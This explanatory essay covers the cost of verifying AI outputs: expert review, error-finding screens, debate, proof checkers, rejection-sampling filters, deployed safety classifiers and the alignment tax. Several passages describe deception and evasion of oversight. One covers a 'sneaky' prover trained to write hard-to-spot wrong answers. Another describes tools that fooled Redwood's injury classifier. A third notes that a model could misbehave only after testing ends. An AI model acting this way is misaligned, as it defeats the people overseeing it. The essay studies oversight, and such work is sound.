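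GDPval's figures suggest how strong the incentive to skip a review could be. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is a little under 2% of all its attempts. Ignoring lesser faults, an $86 review that caught every catastrophe would pay for itself only if a catastrophe cost more than about $4,700. If the firm bore only a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be about $47,000. When a catastrophe costs between those two amounts, the firm saves money by skipping the review, even though the expected loss to everyone combined is more than the review would cost.

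The measured cases support Catalini and colleagues' claim that review is the scarce input. Apart from rework, review took up nearly all the time in GDPval's procedure, and the number of experts determined how Feng and colleagues ran the Erdős project. At the software company, careful human review grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, not as fast as the amount of code.

There is less evidence that firms will deploy whatever they can't afford to check. The software company let many more changes through without human review, but an AI system reviewed most of its code, and the available measures of quality held steady. The company also bears much of the loss from its own bugs, so it is a poor test of a theory about losses that fall on others. Feng and colleagues, who had a reputation to protect, held back their results until experts had finished checking them.

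The theory better fits OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that OpenAI has since retracted some because of mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. That process depends on human attention, so they think a flood of unread proofs makes the good ones harder to find. The publisher does less checking and leaves more of it to readers, much as Catalini and colleagues predict. The harm seems smaller than "pollution" suggests, at least in the 11 OpenAI preprints that *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* examined. All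 11 contained real errors, but their main conclusions held after revision.

The most doubtful part of the theory is that verification stays expensive. An hour of human review may not get cheaper, but each accepted answer can take fewer hours, as happened when Aletheia's verifier discarded most of its answers. How much time this can save depends on how well such screening works and on whether reviewers can avoid reading the whole answer.

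### Screens that keep almost every correct answer

When correct answers are rare, a screen that throws one away may lose a discovery. *One-Sided Verification* therefore sets a limit on how often the screen may reject a correct answer, such as 5%, and then tries to reject as many wrong ones as possible. This amounts to keeping t at 0.95 or above while lowering f. The number of candidates that an expert reads for each correct one is

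1 + f(1 − p)/(tp),

which is one divided by the precision ceiling.

The OSVerify system splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts. One model looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second model, the validator, judges 16 times whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error receives, so a single convincing error is enough to reject it.

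The method relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find, as Christiano argued. The same model was much better at recognising serious errors that had already been pointed out than wrong solutions. On research-level problems, it ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time, but ranked a wrong solution above a right one only 68% of the time.

The next table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that each method rejected under the 5% limit. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to simulate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve.

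| Test set | Vote among 16 overall verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition proofs) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (competition proofs) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

On average, OSVerify would pass 46% fewer wrong solutions to a reviewer than the vote, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. The reviewer would still have a lot to read when correct solutions are rare. If one research proof in a hundred is correct, an expert would read about 68 proofs for each correct one after the vote, 45 after OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator.

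These rejection rates are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results. A user has to set the threshold in advance and may reject more correct solutions than intended. A stricter limit on false rejections can make the screen useless. When the researchers allowed none, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b rejected none of the wrong solutions on Putnam100.

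With stronger models, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake.

The 5% limit makes sense for discoveries like this, where a correct solution is hard to replace. If another correct candidate costs only a few cents, a stricter screen may be better, even if it rejects many correct answers.

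### Answers written to be checked

Developers can also try to shorten each review by training a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this for grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool.

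People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, their accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's. The training therefore makes a helpful model's solutions easier to review, but the same techniques can produce wrong answers that are unusually hard to spot.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, improving on the starting model by roughly half as much. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". Whether it is worth accepting depends on how long a review takes. In GDPval's formula, each percentage point lost from the win rate, w, adds about four minutes of rework, while halving the review time saves about 55 minutes. A professional could therefore accept a drop of up to 13 points in the win rate if reviews took half as long.

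One way to avoid the loss is to leave the solver unchanged and have a second model rewrite its solutions for the reader. This is safe for a proof, because the rewritten proof has to be valid on its own. It is riskier for a long report or a large piece of software, where a clear summary may leave out the fault the reviewer needs to see.

### Debates that come down to one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to replace a long review with one short question. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of an issue, and a person decides which has the better case.

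Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 steps, and a person needs five minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 83 hours. In a debate, the opposing system is rewarded for exposing a mistake, so it identifies a step as wrong, and the person judges only that step. If the opponent can find a mistake whenever there is one, five minutes of human time are enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned this idea into a theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). For arguments that divide into steps this way, their debates need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if the dishonest side has vastly more.

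Experiments so far have mostly measured whether debate makes judges more accurate, not how many hours it saves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that had read the story, compared with 60% without help. For debate to save expert time, a person must also be able to settle the disputed step quickly.

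The theorem's main weakness in practice is its assumption that the opponent can find the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described long arguments that an opponent may suspect are wrong without being able to say which step fails. The person then has no short question to judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the opponent assign probabilities to the steps instead of naming the faulty one. Their guarantee holds only if small changes in those probabilities don't affect the conclusion, and that may not be true of a long chain of reasoning.

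Debate can also help screen solutions before a person checks them. *One-Sided Verification* used debating models to propose errors and a separate validator to check them. This system rejected 84.6% of wrong solutions on Hard2Verify under the 5% limit, compared with 78.8% for voting on the debaters' verdicts.

### What a proof checker leaves for people

Some proofs are too long for any reviewer to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took up hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. AI has made the problem much larger. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved the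 generalised Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. According to CNA, the solution is currently about 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians will need time to check whether it is correct. At ten minutes a page, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read it once.

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to read the proof. People still have to judge whether the result is new and whether the formal statement has the intended meaning, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research*.

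Small details can change the meaning of a formal statement. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if both are natural numbers. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may be false for a trivial reason, or true but much easier to prove than the intended theorem. A reviewer also has to read every definition the statement uses, which can be a lot of work in a new area of mathematics.

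The Erdős project gives a rough idea of how often this matters. A perfect proof checker that screened the 200 graded answers against the problems as Aletheia had read them would have removed the 137 flawed answers and passed the 63 that were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63, or 21%, answered the intended question. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the database had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then realised that Erdős had written the problem down wrongly.

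Researchers can make such faults easier to find. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in formal language, includes easier variants and special cases alongside the main statements. If an AI system disproves a special case known to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. A machine can therefore attempt some of the reviewer's work, but a statement can pass all such tests and still not be the intended one. Jiang and colleagues say that models trained to score how well a formal statement matches the original may also reduce the reviewing, but that a high score does not prove the two mean the same thing.

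A correct proof of the right statement can still leave work for people. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, describes this work in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that someone has to make up for later. Cohn argues that the main value of a solution is the understanding it brings, and that AI systems are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Working through one can take a long time, though he hopes not as long as solving the problem from scratch. Mathematicians also get little credit for polishing someone else's discovery.

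Tao, who has also described verification as the new bottleneck, suggests separating the two kinds of work. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he would rather build new infrastructure for machine-made mathematics than train models to write papers for existing journals. One of his examples is a library of rough, automatically generated proofs that people refine. If a proof checker had already confirmed those proofs, no person would have to vouch for them, and mathematicians could spend their time on the ones they most wanted to understand.

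## Rejection sampling as oversight and the alignment tax

An operator can use the same loop for safety as for accuracy, keeping an output only if a verifier accepts it and otherwise drawing another. An unacceptable output might be a program with a hidden security hole, or instructions for making a weapon. Here p is the share of outputs that are acceptable, and s is the share that the verifier accepts. Both are usually much higher than on a hard math problem, because most of what a good model writes is harmless. But the few bad outputs can do far more damage than a wrong math answer.

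### The alignment tax and the budget for each action

Oversight by rejection takes extra compute and time, and the verifier also discards some good outputs. These burdens are part of the alignment tax, the extra resources a safe system needs or the performance it loses compared with an unsafe one. The tax ranges from zero, where the safe system is just as capable and needs no extra resources, to the case where nobody knows how to make a safe system do the job at all, whatever resources they use.

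The size of the tax matters because developers compete. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Filan that a high tax gives developers a strong incentive to cut corners on safety for money or power. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, from May 2025, describes the safety policies of Anthropic and its competitors as voluntary commitments that the companies could change or abandon. A developer can therefore drop safety measures if the tax becomes too high.

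Christiano calls oversight adequate if the overseer can recognise unacceptable behaviour in any particular case they examine. This definition doesn't limit how much time or effort the examination can take. An overseer might need a week to find a vulnerability that an AI system has hidden in a software change. Such oversight would be adequate in Christiano's sense, but far too slow for a system that makes thousands of changes a day.

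The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that such cases are the main use for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise very capable AI systems. The essay is more concerned with actions that are too numerous for people to study long enough to understand than with actions that no human could ever understand, which are the subject of much of the discussion. Better techniques let an overseer catch more problems in the same amount of time.

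For example, an overseer with $1 million to spend on ten million actions has ten cents for each. A flaw that costs $10 to find will usually get through, even though the whole budget would be enough to find it 100,000 times. According to the essay, this will probably be the usual situation with the first very powerful AI systems, which may not be much smarter than people. The essay acknowledges that for sufficiently subtle actions, a check that is too expensive is in practice no different from an impossible one. Reviews also need to be fast, because an agent that has to wait for one before each risky action gets less done.

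### The cost relative to an unchecked system

An unchecked system uses its first output, which costs c_g. A system that draws until the verifier accepts pays (c_g + c_v)/s on average. Dividing the second cost by the first gives the relative cost of oversight,

(1 + r)/s,

where r is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an output. The table illustrates this with three invented cases.

| Oversight | Share accepted, s | Cost of each draw and its checks | Relative cost |
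|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter, r = 0.1 | 2/3 | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| Human review of everything, r = 50 | 0.8 | 51 | 64 |
| Filter on everything (r = 0.1), human review of 1% (r = 50) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The filter adds 65% to the cost, mostly because of the outputs it discards. Discarding a third of all outputs would add 50% even if the filter were free. With full human review, nearly all the cost is the reviewer's time. An r of 50 is not extreme. If an output costs 8.4 cents, an r of 50 means a review costs $4.20, which pays for about five minutes from a reviewer who earns $50 an hour. Reviews of professional work take much longer.

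Human review of 1% of outputs brings the total down to twice the unchecked cost, but it gives much less protection than full review. If the operator picks the 1% at random, reviewers will see only 1% of the bad outputs that the filter missed. A random sample is useful for estimating how often the filter fails, but reviewers can catch more failures by checking the outputs that the filter scored as most suspicious.

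The relative cost of oversight is lower if the operator already draws and checks several candidates to get a correct answer. In the running example, a correct-looking answer costs $1.36 because the verifier accepts only 13.5% of candidates. If a second 10-cent check examines the accepted answers for safety and passes 90% of them, the cost rises to ($1.36 + $0.10)/0.9, or about $1.63, an increase of 19%. For an operator using single unchecked outputs at 8.4 cents each, the same safety check would raise the cost to 20.4 cents, an increase of 143%. The added cost in cents is higher for the operator who already checks several candidates, because each rejected answer was more expensive to produce. If one check can judge both correctness and safety at the same price, that operator's increase falls from 19% to 11%.

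### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested oversight by rejection on a deliberately simple task. A model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce or worsen a physical injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. People could recognise injuries, so oversight was adequate in Christiano's sense, but the researchers assumed that human review of every output would be too expensive in real use. They therefore trained a classifier to check the outputs.

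The generator was a 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on fan fiction. The classifier had 304 million parameters and was trained on 166,210 examples, most of which contractors had labelled as injurious or not. The system sampled completions until the classifier accepted one or it reached 100 attempts.

The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that it accepted a completion only if it estimated the chance of an injury at below about 0.2%. This threshold rejected roughly 30% of ordinary completions, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. But when people compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

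Before filtering, about 2.4% of completions contained an injury. In a test set of 100,033 labelled examples, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 0.003% of filtered completions contained an injury, a reduction by a factor of about 800. The precision ceiling gives the same result, about 3 bad completions per 100,000 accepted, with p = 0.976, t = 0.745 and f = 0.0008. Because the estimate depends on only two misses, the true rate could be several times higher.

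Rejection sampling took more compute than a 30% rejection rate would lead one to expect. The classifier rejected 50 to 60% of the completions it saw during sampling, because prompts that often lead to injuries need many more draws. Suppose the classifier accepts 75% of completions for nine prompts in ten and only 10% for the tenth. With one draw per prompt, it rejects about 30% of completions, but the system needs an average of 2.2 draws per prompt to get an accepted one. Applying the simple formula, 1/s, to the average acceptance rate would give about 1.5. For an accurate estimate, an operator needs to calculate 1/s for each prompt and average the results.

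Most of the project's effort went into adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a classifier and training on them. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and a language model paraphrased these to produce more. Later, the contractors used a tool that showed which words affected the score most and suggested replacements. This training increased the time needed to find a new passage that fooled the classifier from about 13 minutes to 26. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the estimated failure rate was 0.002% for the final classifier and 0.003% for the original.

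The team later said the tone of its first public account had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but random samples still contained failures. One researcher used the attack tools for about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough for the system to accept it. The team also suspected that some of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks it had trained on.

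The results are good evidence that a small filter can remove most recognisable failures from ordinary outputs with moderate overhead, but much weaker evidence about an adversary looking for the remaining ones. The small loss of quality may also be specific to the task. A story can usually continue just as well without an injury, but a request for help with virology may have no useful answer that a cautious filter would accept. Ziegler and colleagues also filtered only one sentence at a time, and a failure rate of 0.003% per sentence gives about a 26% chance of at least one injury in 10,000 sentences.

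### What deployed safety classifiers cost

Companies now run filters on the traffic of their most capable models. These mostly guard against users who want dangerous help, not against a model that works against its operator. They usually block the response or pass the request to a weaker model instead of sampling again, since a new sample would answer the same dangerous request. The filters therefore use extra compute and also lead to refusals of some harmless requests.

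*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that screens both requests and responses. The system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the earlier system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

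Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that these drawbacks limited where Anthropic could deploy the system. They first had one classifier read each response together with the request. This catches attacks in which a harmless-looking answer uses code words that the request defined. The new filter was harder to fool but took 50% more computing than the earlier system.

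Screening in two stages then reduced the cost. A small classifier, about a third as expensive to run as the main one, screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on one exchange costs 1, the two stages cost an average of about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so making it cheaper would save the most.

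The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. For a typical 27-billion-parameter model, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe forwards about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, so total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Redwood's researchers had suggested a similar approach in 2022, building a classifier into the generator so that filtering would take almost no extra compute, but had not tried it.

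| Safeguard | Extra computing | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% more refusals |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% of queries refused |

Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries on production traffic. Measured against that version, the new design reduced refusals by about a third, not by the 87% implied by the table. The improvement in robustness is clearer. People paid to attack the new system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design, though these figures cover only the attacks that people tried.

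Other safeguards use more computing. OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches, equal to 19% of the computing used for everything else. In its system, small classifiers flag content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a reasoning model then checks that content against a written policy. For images and video, the reasoning model evaluates outputs step by step as they are generated.

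A model can also review its own conversations with little extra compute. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that prompts the model to write a brief safety assessment. Because the conversation is already in the chip's memory, the model has to process little more than the instruction and its own verdict. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

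That false-positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The assessments work better for deciding what people should look at first, and each includes a priority score for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues use them as an additional layer of defence, and report using them to find large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

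An average refusal rate can hide a large burden on one group of users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, so the alignment tax for biologists was most of the difference in capability between the two models. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger any such fallback. But an immunologist found that ordinary cancer terminology triggered it.

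In August, a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic says that without a very broad filter at launch, it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months. A delay would also have been an alignment tax, but on every user rather than mainly on those who asked about biology.

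### What selection does to rare bad outputs

A low average error rate is weak evidence about any one kind of failure. Suppose the generator produces a particular bad output on a certain prompt with probability u. Best-of-N can return this output only if it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − u)^N. This is at most Nu, so best-of-N can make the output at most N times as likely, however badly the verifier misjudges it. If the output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single draw, choosing the best of 100 raises its probability to at most one in 10,000.

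The probability comes close to that limit when the verifier scores the bad output above everything else. If the verifier always gives it the lowest score, best-of-N returns it only when all N draws are bad, which happens with probability u^N. For u = 1% and N = 10, the probability of returning a bad output ranges from 10^−20 to 9.6%, depending on the verifier.

The corresponding result for a filter that draws until it accepts something is

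u × a/s,

where a is the probability that the filter accepts this particular bad output. If the filter never recognises it, a is one, and the bad output becomes more common by a factor of 1/s, because the filter discards some of the alternatives. At s = 2/3, that is an increase of 50%. A filter with a very low average false acceptance rate can still have such a blind spot. For example, it might catch every bad output of one common kind and miss every one of a rare, more dangerous kind.

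Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, rely on this limit on how much selection can amplify a risk. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring action will exploit any error in its scoring. A quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If a random action from that distribution causes an expected $1 of hidden damage, a random action from the top tenth causes at most an expected $10.

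Best-of-N and a quantilizer with q = 1/N can each make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, but best-of-N selects lower-ranked outputs on average. The best of ten random draws is at the 91st percentile on average, while a random choice from the top tenth is at the 95th. Rejection sampling with a score threshold is exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the acceptance rate. An operator who knows the score that marks off the top tenth can therefore implement a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing until an output exceeds that score, which takes ten draws on average.

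This guarantee only limits risk to a multiple of the generator's own, so it helps little if the generator often behaves badly. It also weakens when the system selects repeatedly during one task. If a harm requires a particular sequence of ten choices, and the system picks the best of ten options each time, the harm can become up to 10^10 times as likely. Choosing once among ten complete plans limits the increase to a factor of ten.

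Ziegler and colleagues suggest that, if rejection sampling were too slow for production, a developer could train the generator against the classifier so that more of its outputs pass. Each later use would then take less computation. But training removes the limit on how much more likely an output can become. An output that the generator almost never produced can become one it produces all the time, including an output that the classifier wrongly accepts. Some of the alignment tax of rejection sampling is therefore the extra computation needed to keep that limit.

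### Whether a checked system can stay competitive

The tax can probably be kept low, based on measured costs. Checks that reuse the model's own computation add about 1% to computing costs, and deployed filters pass more than 99.9% of ordinary traffic. With r = 0.01 and s = 0.9995, the relative cost is 1.011. Labeling data and training a classifier is a one-off expense, which is small per user for a company with millions of users. Where acceptance is low, training on verified samples can raise it. In the earlier filter example, raising s from 2/3 to 0.99 cuts the extra cost from 65% to 11%.

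These figures mostly concern dangers that people can describe in advance and that most users never ask about. A general check on the quality and honesty of an agent's work would have to examine every task closely, so r would be higher and s lower. The classifiers' 1% is therefore better evidence that companies can afford to block known kinds of misuse than that they can afford to oversee AI systems in general.

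Rejection sampling also catches fewer bad outputs when the generator and verifier share errors. Suppose a model produces one bad output in 1,000, and the verifier misses one bad output in 100. If the errors are independent, one output in 100,000 is bad and gets through. But if the verifier learned from similar data and misses half of the model's bad outputs, one in 2,000 gets through, which is 50 times as many. The relative cost is almost the same in both cases, so the operator can't detect the problem from it.

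Using different kinds of verifier can reduce this overlap in errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the main classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, and used less compute. Self-assessment is more exposed to shared errors, since an attack that gets a model to help may also get it to judge the conversation harmless.

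Rare catastrophic failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a filtered system produces no failures in n random trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million labelled outputs. At the roughly 33 cents per example that Redwood estimated for its simple task, labelling them would cost about $1 million. A single large service may produce more than three million outputs in a day. The test would also need the same kinds of input that the system receives in real use. Ziegler points out that a model working against its developers could wait for clear signs that testing is over, or misbehave at random so rarely that tests would probably miss it.

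The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability of such failures from a model's internal workings, without waiting for one to occur. Its researchers want to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. If this worked, much of the computation needed for oversight would happen during training instead of for every output. For some simple networks, they have methods that estimate average behaviour more efficiently than sampling. The harder step is to identify the structure that training has put into a model and use it to correct the estimate, and they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this.

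Oversight by rejection also fails when nobody can judge the work, however much time they have. The dispute over whether evaluation is easier than generation matters most here. If an overseer rejects everything they don't understand and can assess only one output in 50, a check with r = 0.1 makes each accepted output 55 times as expensive as an unchecked one. The outputs that pass will also tend to be the simplest and most familiar, so the overseer loses much of the novel work that made a more capable system worth using.
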